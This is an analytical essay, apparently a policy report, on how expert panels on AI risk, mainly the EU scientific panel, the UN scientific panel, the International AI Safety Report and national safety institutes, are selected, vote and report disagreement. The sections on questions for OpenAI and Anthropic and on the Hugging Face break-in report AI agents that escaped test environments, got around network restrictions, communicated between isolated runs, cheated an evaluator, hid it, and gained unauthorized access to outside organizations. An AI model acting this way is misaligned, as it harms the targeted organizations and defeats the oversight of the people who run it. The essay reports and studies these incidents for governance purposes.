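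An average also hides how the panel should respond to new evidence. If METR reported a model that could copy itself and resist shutdown, the skeptics would raise their estimate tenfold. The worried members, already at 20%, could not, because the result would exceed 100%. A government told only the panel's average of 10% would not know how much to change its own estimate.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, argues that a single probability suits dice better than AI, where the main problem is ignorance. If a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. These lower and upper limits, called belief and plausibility, show how much is unknown, which a single number would hide. A panel could similarly report its estimate as a range, with the reasons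 for each limit.

An oversight body may not need to agree on the probability of catastrophe to make a decision. Suppose a precaution would prevent the catastrophe completely. A member who puts the risk at 20% should support the precaution if the catastrophe would be at least 4 times as bad as taking it needlessly. For a member at 0.12%, where the skeptics ended up, the catastrophe would have to be about 830 times as bad. A catastrophe is easily that much worse than a needless extra safety test on a new model, so both members should vote for the test. The participants in these studies seem to have reasoned this way. In the 2022 tournament, both groups would have given AI the largest share of extra money for reducing existential risks, and one skeptic in the collaboration called even a 1% risk high. But if needlessly imposing a long halt to AI development would do, say, a hundredth as much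 harm as the catastrophe, the camps would split over the halt, and the decision would depend on which camp had more seats.

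## The European Union's sixty-member scientific panel

The European Union's scientific panel on AI can formally warn that a model is dangerous only if 31 of its 60 members agree, so a warning may depend on how many were already worried. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the panel on June 1, 2026. It advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

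Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's warnings for a year, until its own full powers of investigation began in August 2026. The panel started late and existed for only the last two months of that period.

### Who may join

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Each EU country, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have one to three nationals on the panel, if qualified people apply. Nationals of these thirty countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission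 prefers the one whose gender has fewer members.

Candidates applied in the summer of 2025 through the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). They needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, which cover subjects as different as measuring the computing power used in training, discrimination, and models that deceive people or escape control.

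None of the selection criteria concerns how dangerous a candidate thinks AI is. The regulation's preamble mentions "diverse perspectives", but only as a reason to admit people from outside Europe. The Commission therefore selected for expertise and diversity of background, and any diversity of views on AI risk was a by-product.

The application form may have discouraged people with well-known views. Candidates had to disclose whether they had held a position in the past five years in which they "defended an opinion" in the field, and the form also covers shares, patents and consulting work. A disclosure does not disqualify anyone, but if the Commission finds a conflict of interest, it can reject the candidate or bar a member from certain discussions and votes. The FDA has a similar concern about "intellectual bias" on its drug committees.

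Barring members from a vote could hurt the supporters of a formal warning but not its opponents. A warning needs a majority of all sixty members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If the Commission barred six members who were worried about AI risk, the supporters could lose six votes and would still need 31.

Members have more security than those of the US vaccine committee, whom the health secretary could dismiss at any time. Under the regulation, the Commission can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. The call for applications adds the vaguer ground that a member can no longer contribute effectively. But all sixty terms began together and will end in 2028, when the Commission could replace the whole panel without dismissing anyone. Members who want a second term also have a reason to please or impress the Commission.

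### What the membership list reveals

The European Commission followed the nationality rules closely, according to its published list. All 27 EU countries have at least one member, and seven have the maximum of three. The EU countries, Norway and Iceland together account for 49 members, one more than the minimum. The other eleven members include two Americans, two Canadians and two Britons. Most of the sixty work at universities.

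Panel members from different countries can share a professional background. Five members work or have worked at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the university. They come from Ireland, Italy, Spain, Austria and Finland, so each counts towards a different country's quota. The members chose one of the five, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as chair. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers (ELLIS, 2026). Former colleagues have probably read many of the same papers and heard the same arguments, though they can still disagree strongly.

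The members come from different fields. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, sits alongside Michèle Finck, a law professor, and Judith Simon, who studies the ethics of information technology. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. The rules allow former employees because they restrict only current ties.

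It is much harder to tell how far their beliefs differ. Someone might test models for deception because they think a catastrophe is likely, or because they think even a 1% chance deserves attention. The declaration form has no question about how likely the member thinks a catastrophe is, or how likely it would have to be for them to support action. The panel may well be more worried than AI researchers in general, because the call sought experts on loss of control, and people in Field's survey who knew safety concepts tended to worry more. But that correlation was weak, so this is only a guess. The Commission could survey the members anonymously and use the results when it makes the next appointments.

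### Three, twenty and thirty-one members

The panel can take three kinds of action, and each needs more support than the last.

| Action | Members needed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing with outside groups | 3 | The chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organize it |
| Request for a company's documents or information | 20 (one-third) | The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate |
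| Formal warning about a model (a "qualified alert") | 31 (a majority of all members) | The AI Office has two weeks to consider it, and may take no action |

Any member can start preparing an alert. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the panel can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert can lead the AI Office to demand documents, test the model or require changes. It can also lead the Commission to designate the model as a systemic risk, after which its provider must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

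It seems sensible to require more members' support for steps with greater consequences. A hearing costs little, so three members are enough to request one, whereas an alert could be expensive for a company. Twenty worried members can look for evidence even if the other forty see no point in it, but they cannot issue an alert on their own.

However, very few members would see the evidence. When the AI Office obtains a company's documents at the panel's request, it can show them only to the rapporteur, who leads the task, and the contributors, who assist. The Commission may appoint one rapporteur and two contributors for each task, after consulting the chair. If an alert depended on those documents, the other 57 members would have to rely on what these three could tell them.

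The law creates a hidden profile here, because confidentiality rules may stop the three from sharing what they know. If the three misread the documents, all sixty could make the same mistake. Choosing both a member worried about AI risk and a skeptic for the task might therefore do more good than adding either kind of member to the full panel.

### Silence and minority opinions

Because an alert needs a majority of all members, low turnout could block it. Suppose 45 members vote, 28 in favor and 17 against. The alert fails, although 62% of those who voted supported it.

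The regulation requires the panel's rules of procedure to cover voting, "including through silence procedure". Under a typical silence procedure, a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. If the fifteen members who did not vote in this example counted as supporters, the alert would pass with 43 votes. Some of the fifteen might never have read the proposal, so counting them would defeat the purpose of requiring a majority of all the members. A silence procedure is therefore better suited to routine documents than to alerts about dangerous models.

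The regulation does not mention minority opinions, so the panel can decide how to handle them in its own rules, which it adopts by majority. But it also needs the agreement of its secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's research center. The AI Office, which receives the panel's warnings, can therefore veto a rule on how members publish their disagreements.

The panel's rules of procedure must be public. The European Commission's web page on the panel, last updated on November 5, has the members' names and declarations but does not mention rules of procedure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Advisory Forum, a separate body that represents companies and civil society, adopted its rules on November 16.

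The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but the regulation does not require it to publish how members voted, so an opinion that passed 31–29 could look the same as one that passed 60–0. If the panel wants readers to see the difference, it could require every opinion to include the vote count and any dissenters' reasons.

### Two camps and two thresholds

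An example with invented numbers shows how the mix of members, their independence and the threshold affect one another. Suppose twenty members are worried about AI, and the probability that each votes for an alert is 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not. For each of the other forty, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.05. The table compares the real threshold of 31 votes with a threshold of 20.

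| How members vote | Votes needed | Real danger caught | False alarm when there is no danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 31 | 43% | Almost never |
| Independently | 20 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| Each camp as a block | 31 | 30% | 5% |
| Each camp as a block | 20 | 93% | 43% |

If members vote independently and the danger is real, an alert gets an average of 18 votes from the worried camp and 12 from the others. The total of 30 is one short of the threshold, so the panel misses the danger slightly more often than it catches it. If there is no danger, the average is 8 + 2 = 10 votes. A threshold of 20, halfway between these averages, would rarely lead to the wrong decision, because the total of sixty independent votes rarely differs from its average by that much. The same effect makes large majorities reliable in Condorcet's theorem.

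Suppose that everyone in a camp votes the same way, perhaps because they all follow the same respected colleague, but the two camps still decide separately. Only the camp of forty can reach 31 votes, so the twenty worried members have no effect, and the panel catches 30% of real dangers. With a threshold of 20, either camp can issue an alert alone. The panel then misses a real danger only if both camps miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of the time. But it avoids a false alarm only if neither camp votes for one, which happens 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of the time.

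The effect of adding worried members depends on whether members vote independently or in blocks. If they vote independently and 31 votes are needed, a panel with ten worried members would catch a real danger only about 3% of the time, and a panel with thirty about 97%. If they vote in blocks, thirty worried members would do slightly worse than twenty, because neither camp could reach 31 alone. Both would have to agree, which happens 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time when the danger is real. An authority that appoints more worried people to make a panel more alert may therefore achieve nothing if they all vote together.

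The better threshold also depends on how common real dangers are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose one suspicious model in ten is dangerous and the camps vote as blocks. About 40% of alerts would then be justified with a threshold of 31, compared with 19% with a threshold of 20. The lower threshold is still better if missing a danger is more than about five and a half times as bad as raising a false alarm. The AI Office only has to consider an alert within two weeks, so a false alarm should usually be far less harmful than a missed danger. The main objection to the lower threshold is that officials might stop taking the panel seriously if four out of five alerts were mistaken.

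The panel's actual rules partly solve this problem, because twenty members are enough to request information. Suppose the worried members use that power, and what the panel learns raises the others' probability of supporting a justified alert from 0.3 to 0.5. If members vote independently, the chance of reaching the 31 votes needed for an alert would rise from 43% to about 98%. This works only if the AI Office grants the request and the three members who see the documents can explain them to the rest of the panel.

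Real members would be neither fully independent nor perfectly united, though private first estimates and simultaneous votes would bring them closer to independence.

### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The panel's first important work followed two incidents in the summer of 2026. During security tests in July, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, through a previously unknown flaw (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

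The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

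On October 9 the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about models escaping control. Members also discussed whether people can still monitor what models do, and the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves. The European Commission says the panel has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. The companies had to report every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. Uuk cites a news report that the Commission also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

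A varied panel is well suited to writing questions because its members do not have to agree. A question that only one of the sixty members thinks of can still go on the list, even though it would have lost a vote. Worried members and skeptics should both want to know how often models escape, even if they expect different answers. The request for every case, not just the two that made headlines, is particularly useful because both sides can check their expectations against a count of incidents. However, the Commission has not said which questions came from the panel, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office would have asked them anyway.

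The panel's second regular meeting, on November 23, was mostly about planning. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and invited members to suggest topics for future work. Members then discussed priorities for work on model evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Commission mentions no vote or alert in its account of the meeting. The panel seems to have influenced the inquiry by advising the AI Office informally, without using its power to request information, which requires the support of twenty members.

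Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the two incidents, because the Act exempts research and the models escaped during testing. Virkkunen says the law covers a model's whole life cycle, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The panel's scientists can explain how a model escaped, but their views on AI risk do not affect what the exemption means.

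On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal cases against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. Faisal notes that a company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both incidents were already public when the panel discussed them, so even a successful case would not show that its members can recognize a danger before it becomes public.

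## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI describe the evidence for governments but make no recommendations. Unlike the EU's panel, neither takes a formal vote on whether a model is dangerous. Governments therefore learn about disagreements among the experts only if somebody writes them into the text.

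### A chair with the last word

The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report after the AI summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the project's rules, which call for experts "across a breadth of views" and, where relevant, with a diversity of backgrounds. Unlike the EU's selection criteria, these rules explicitly call for diversity of belief. They also require the writers to show where and why experts disagree.

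How far that happens depends mostly on the chair, who appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on scope, content and wording. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organization of mostly rich economies) each nominate someone to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If the nominees disagree about a passage, the chair and the secretariat first look for wording everyone can accept, and if they find none, the chair decides. The nominees then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

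Only the nominees have this right. A hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and most were not nominees. According to its abstract, the experts "collectively" had full discretion over the content, but under the rules a writer who thinks a chapter is wrong can only try to persuade the chair.

Giving the chair the last word prevents a government's nominee from deleting an inconvenient finding, whereas governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. It also lets the chair keep a minority view that a vote would have removed. But nobody can outvote a chair who misjudges the evidence. The chair also picks the writers, and could easily, without meaning to, pick people who reason in similar ways.

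### Differing views in 2024 and 2026

At least one nominee has used the right to dissent. In a note in the May 2024 interim report, Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, objected to the report's tone. He worried that readers would think humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that the report would therefore influence policymakers less. His note does not dispute any particular finding.

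There was little recorded dissent among more than thirty nominees, perhaps because they largely agreed, but nominees also have reasons to keep quiet. The member list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes sharing and promoting the findings at home among their tasks, and someone who has to promote a report will hesitate to add a dissent to it. A government can also decline to back the report, as the United States did with the 2026 edition, and readers cannot tell from that which findings, if any, it disputed.

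The editions also describe disagreement differently. In 2024, Bengio's team wrote that experts disagreed about whether AI progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. The 2026 edition instead says it is plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The first wording tells readers that experts hold competing views, while the second could describe experts who are all equally unsure. A government might respond to competing views by asking each camp what evidence would change its mind, but if the experts are all unsure, it may only be able to prepare for several outcomes. On loss of control, both editions report that some experts find it implausible and others take it seriously.

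### Forty members from 37 countries

The UN panel has forty members, and no one person controls its text. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the fall of 2025, or about 65 for each seat, according to the UN's *FAQ*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres put forward forty names.

The selection criteria were expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, a balance of regions and genders, and the inclusion of people from developing countries. Governments' nominations also received "due consideration". The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. Members come from universities, companies, civil society groups and technical organizations. They include physicists, doctors, economists, a philosopher and a journalist, Maria Ressa of the Philippines, who won the Nobel Peace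 Prize. In March 2026 the members elected Ressa and Bengio as co-chairs.

As with the EU's panel, the selectors balanced candidates' backgrounds, but none of the published criteria concerned how dangerous a candidate thought AI was.

The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Euronews (2026) reported that Guterres called the panel's adoption a "foundational step". The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the US delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN. The other 74 of the UN's 193 members abstained or did not vote. The wide margin helps the panel's legitimacy but is not evidence of the range of views among its members, because governments voted on the list as a whole and the US objected to the UN's role.

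A panel balanced by nationality can also include several people who work for one country's companies. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, found that four of the UN panel's forty members work mainly for big American technology companies (Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). The list of nationalities doesn't show this, because the panel's two Americans are both academics, while Silvio Savarese of Salesforce is listed as Italian and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind as French. The EU's rules would have barred anyone employed by an AI provider.

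### What "a broad consensus" can hide

The UN panel published its preliminary report on July 1, 2026. In a disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says the content represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement"; by "unilateral" they presumably meant "unanimous".

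The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had already used almost the same wording in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), except that it claimed only a "majority consensus".

Such a disclaimer is compatible with very different patterns of disagreement. Suppose a report makes 100 findings and each of the forty panel members privately rejects five of them, for a total of 200 objections. If the objections are spread evenly, each finding has two opponents, and "broad consensus" is a fair description. If they all fall on the same ten findings, half the panel rejects each of those ten. Readers can't tell which happened, and the findings most likely to attract objections are probably those about catastrophe, where experts disagree most.

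Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the panel defeated its purpose by playing down scientific disagreement, which its mandate is to document alongside consensus. They ask the panel to explain what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions, and to present competing views with the evidence for each.

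One sentence in the summary shows how smoothing can work. The panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A member who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 50% could both sign that, because "may" doesn't specify a probability.

When every member must accept a text, a more varied panel can also agree on less. The three members from the earlier example, who estimated the risk of catastrophe at 5%, 20% and 65%, could all sign a statement that the risk is at least 5%. If a fourth member joins with an estimate of 0.1%, the four can agree only that it is at least 0.1%. The agreed minimum falls fiftyfold, while the average falls only from 30% to about 22.5%. Unless newcomers change somebody's mind, adding them to a consensus body can remove statements from its text but never add any. A varied panel can say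 more if it also reports where its members differ.

### Whose priorities?

Tucker and colleagues also question the panel's emphasis. They think it focuses on the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and covers the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems in less depth. They write that this emphasis mirrors the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they argue that without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, nobody can tell whether the emphasis came from considered judgment or from who happened to be appointed.

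The executive summary only partly supports this. It describes present harms first, including sexual images of children, chatbots that reinforce users' delusions, and misleading content. It then covers catastrophe, followed by the concentration of power. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* lists seven domains, including economics, human rights and child safety as well as security.

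The summary does match both co-chairs' interests, though. Bengio has long warned about losing control of AI. Ressa has spent her career on what happens when lies spread faster than facts, and one of the report's main headings is about AI eroding "shared reality", a phrase she often uses. The published record doesn't show whether the co-chairs shaped the text or the panel elected them because most members already shared their concerns.

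Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, goes further and finds Bengio's outlook in the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". The panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and leaves out who designed them or set their goals. Salvaggio thinks this shifts attention from companies to machines, but also quotes the panel's finding that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm. The case that Bengio caused the change in wording is weak. The OECD had already dropped "human-defined" in 2023, before the panel existed, so his influence is not needed to explain most of the change.

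### The co-chairs' defense

The co-chairs answered some of these points in advance when they presented the report. Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to a UN transcript of the briefing. She said that when forty scientists have to agree, they move towards the center, and the most contested claims need the most evidence and negotiation. On this account, readers can be sure that even the panel's skeptics accept what remains after the smoothing.

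That would be valuable, because a government could treat every finding as reliable. But Ressa also called the report "the minimum we all agree on", which is a stronger claim than the disclaimer. If no member has to endorse every point, some members may disagree with some points, and then the report is not strictly a minimum. Governments also cannot tell from a minimum whether most members would go slightly further or much further.

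Ressa also defended the value of a clear message. She said careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and lose out to louder voices, and she hoped the report would bring countries "to the same reality". A government that would rather do nothing could quote any published dissent as proof that the science is unsettled, as opponents of climate policy have done with small disagreements among scientists. This is a serious reason to limit dissent, but a hidden disagreement becomes public once a member tells a journalist about it. Publishing that 37 of 40 members accept a finding would give a clear message and be harder to discredit.

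The short timetable is a better excuse, since forty people can't be expected to map every scientific dispute about AI in so little time. The members met for the first time in March, and Ressa said they wrote the report in about a month and a half. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports. Most of the panel's members had never worked together, and Oweke adds that they meet mainly online and had to invent their own procedures because the governments that founded the panel couldn't agree on any.

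But time pressure does not explain the lack of numbers. An anonymous survey asking members to accept or reject each of the twenty main findings would have taken perhaps an hour. The panel could have printed the results beside the findings without changing the text. The Federal Reserve publishes its members' unsigned forecasts in a similar way.

The panel can also reply that its mandate is to document disagreements in science, not those among its own members, and to some extent it does document them. At the briefing, Bengio said the report stresses how uncertain AI's future is. Some researchers expect progress to stall, while others expect it to continue exponentially. Ressa said that economists' forecasts of AI's effects differ by an order of magnitude, and that the report flags economic growth and jobs as areas where scientists cannot draw confident conclusions. If Tucker and colleagues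 mean that the panel hides all disagreement, they go too far, but they are right that readers do not learn where the forty members stand.

Bengio also distinguished truth from preferences, which parallels the distinction between belief diversity and preference diversity. He said that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted", and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. This is why the panel describes evidence and leaves decisions to a separate meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The separation should help members share what they know, since nobody has to distort a finding to win a policy. It cannot be complete, because deciding which risks deserve the most space depends partly on what one thinks matters most.

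### Two readings of one break-in

On September 21, 2026, the UN panel published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Experts disagree sharply about what the incident means, so the brief is a good test of whether the panel presents rival interpretations.

According to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the agents got around network restrictions between May and July and communicated between test runs that were meant to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

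The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), gives two interpretations. The "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that today's training can give agents their own goals, and that agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they do. Better security should be enough if the first interpretation explains everything, but if the second is also true, the same measures may fail against a more capable agent that understands and plans around them.

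The panel presented more than one interpretation. It also separated what had happened from what might happen later, and gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes a passage from the brief in which the panel notes that some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as "highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate exists.

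These critics hold a third view and argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules, the agents will take harmful shortcuts. In their view, the company is therefore responsible, and ordinary liability law is the remedy. The brief discusses liability but raises difficulties, such as proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care.

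The two sides agree on more of the facts than they seem to. The panel also explains how training can produce agents that exploit loopholes, and Bengio named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The third covers poor security. The two sides disagree mainly about whom to blame and what to do, and better evidence about the agents may not settle that. The remaining factual dispute is about intentions. The critics say it is well known that AI systems have none, and they object when the panel compares the agents' notes to motivated reasoning. The science does not justify that certainty, but the critics are right that an agent's written reasoning may not show what caused its behavior.

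The panel still gives little detail about the rival views. "Some experts" and "others" could mean twenty members against twenty or 38 against two, so a reader who assumes an even split may be giving a fringe view too much weight. The summary also doesn't name a result that would favor one interpretation. One way to get such a result would be to put agents with different training in the same badly secured environment. If they all break out, the environment is probably the main problem, but if only some do, training matters too.

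Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports. The panel released this brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were meeting in New York. The press release includes a stronger claim than anything in the July summary, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A fast warning has to skip some review, but the panel put its most alarming conclusion in the format that would have given members the least time to object.

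### Donors and undeclared interests

Members of the UN panel must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. The UN generally cites this rule in response to questions about independence, and says its officials neither direct the science nor approve the findings. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the July report contains no declarations for individual members, so outsiders cannot check them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the EU's AI panel also publishes its members' declarations.

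The UN panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The July report names them but does not list the amounts or conditions of their donations. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture. The field has a small pool of people and funders, and the critics have connections too, which they or their publisher disclose. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published the criticism has also received money from the Omidyar Network.

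Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in September. Byline Times had reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel assessed the two companies' conduct that same month.

It is hard to say which way such ties would push someone. An investor in an AI company loses money if governments restrict its products, but Salvaggio argues that warnings about AI's terrifying power are free advertising for the companies that sell it. The record of the FDA's committees also suggests that a financial tie alone is not enough to predict how a member will lean. Several members depending on the same donor would be a bigger concern for a panel's accuracy, because their biases would not average out.

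### The same people and the same evidence

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's panel. He has also been a member of the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, contributed to the 2025 safety report and serves on the UN panel. When these bodies agree, a government may think several independent groups have confirmed a finding.

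The bodies' agreement is worth less when their shared members have more influence. Suppose one person serves on three bodies, and that person's judgment makes up half of each body's conclusion. The other half comes from colleagues who are independent of the shared member and of the other two bodies. If the errors in both halves have the same variance, the errors of any two bodies have a correlation of 0.5. The three bodies are then equivalent to 1.5 independent ones by Clemen and Winkler's formula. If the shared member's judgment makes up only a fifth of each conclusion, the correlation is about 0.06, and the three bodies are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones.

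By this reasoning, Bengio's seat on the EU's panel matters little, since he is one of sixty. His role in the International AI Safety Report matters most, because he has the final say on its text. His role on the UN panel is probably in between. He shares the chair with Ressa, and thirty-eight others can object, but co-chairs have more say than other members over what a panel discusses.

Overlap also has benefits. Someone who sits on three bodies can tell each what the others have found, and few people have both Bengio's expertise and the trust of governments. At the July briefing, Bengio was also more careful than his reputation might suggest. When asked about urgency, he described how AI might improve itself, called this one plausible scenario among several, and said he was "agnostic" about how soon it might happen.

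Whether panels use the same evidence may matter more than whether they share members. The panel based its September brief on statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. Members of the EU's panel discussed loss of control in October with the same incidents in the news. If METR misread the agents' records, both panels could repeat the mistake even if they had no members in common. Tucker and colleagues found a similar weakness in the July report, which warns that AI developers test their own systems but relies heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them.

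The bodies could reduce both problems without asking anyone to resign. Each could state which of its findings rest on evidence that another body has also used. When two bodies study the same incident, a member who led the first study could let others draft the second. The UN panel could try this in its next annual report, which it is preparing for the governments' meeting in New York in May 2027.

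## National AI safety institutes and company safety boards

International panels mostly judge evidence that others produce. Much of it comes from government institutes that test AI models and from evaluators to whom the companies give access. The companies' own boards decide whether to release a model.

### Institutes that do not vote

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government offices, each with a head and a staff. They test new models under voluntary agreements with AI companies. Nobody votes on whether a model is dangerous, so differences in belief affect the results through hiring, the choice of tests and outside review.

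Diversity of views may matter most in the choice of tests. If everyone who designs the tests thinks a model could never escape its operators' control, nobody will test for it, and the institute's reports will contain no evidence on the question. Readers could easily take that lack of evidence as a sign that the risk is low.

A change of government can alter that choice. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the British institute in November 2023, with Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its first chair. Labour won power in July 2024. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks and gained a team on criminal misuse. The political philosopher Rob Reich considered this little more than rebranding (Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs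 in AI Governance*).

Reich worked at the American institute from April 2024 to January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Congress never authorized or funded it, so the Commerce Department paid for a very small staff out of what he calls "couch change". Stanford University lent Reich to the government at no cost, and he considers this one of his main qualifications for the job. A shortage of money can narrow the range of views on a staff by favoring people whose employers can afford to lend them.

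The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had come from President Biden's White House and left soon after President Trump took office. In June 2025 the new administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name. The renamed center still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Reich had hoped this testing would survive because both parties fear such weapons. The center also assesses foreign models and opposes foreign rules that officials consider burdensome for American companies.

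Ministers can change what an institute's staff study by rewriting its remit, so neither government had to pack a committee the way Kennedy packed the vaccine advisory committee. No law requires the remit to be fairly balanced.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In March 2024 VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that staff and scientists at the US institute's parent agency had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. It cited at least two anonymous sources. The objectors worried that Christiano's ties to effective altruism, and to the view that protecting distant future generations is a moral priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano had publicly estimated a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people.

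People were already arguing about what the institute was for. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) described a quarrel that same week over whether "AI safety" should cover bias, fraud and surveillance as well as extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction for years, wanted a separate name for each problem. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on AI rights in the Biden White House, replied that the term had always been broad and that others were trying to narrow it. Albergotti sided with Yudkowsky on this, comparing a broad institute to a workplace safety inspector who also has to prevent discrimination and reduce carbon emissions.

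Much of that quarrel was about what people wanted a small staff to study first, and appointing someone with a different estimate of extinction risk would not settle that.

Christiano's defenders pointed to his expertise. At OpenAI he had helped invent the standard method for training models on human ratings of the models' answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where a team ran some of the first tests of whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources. Very few people had done such work. The Commerce Department appointed him in April 2024, and he took charge of developing the institute's tests.

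The critics had a point, because one person who designs the tests has far more effect on the results than one member of a panel of sixty, and colleagues can't outvote him. But the job was narrow. The agreements with companies mainly covered weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, and whether a model gives usable instructions for a weapon doesn't depend on the tester's views about extinction. The institute also could not block a release, and Reich says its staff took care to explain that they did not certify models as safe. Nobody has compared its tests with those a different head might have produced, so the dispute remains unresolved.

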